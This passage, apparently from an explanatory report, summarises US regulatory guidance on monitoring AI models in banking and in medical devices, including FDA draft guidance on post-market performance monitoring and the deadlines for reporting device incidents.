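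The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to agents, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. For the models it does cover, the guidance recommends ongoing monitoring and comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes. Banks decide how often to do this, based on the model's nature and importance and how often new data arrive. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues sets no limits either.

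The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that works as a medical device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. In draft guidance from January 2025, it encouraged manufacturers to plan how to monitor a device's performance after sale, because patients and equipment can differ from those in the original tests. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure performance in real use and what should trigger a closer investigation. Neither document sets a sampling rate, a detection delay or a false-alarm limit.

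Device manufacturers do have binding deadlines for reporting deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. They generally have 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a serious risk to public health. As in the EU, the period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event.
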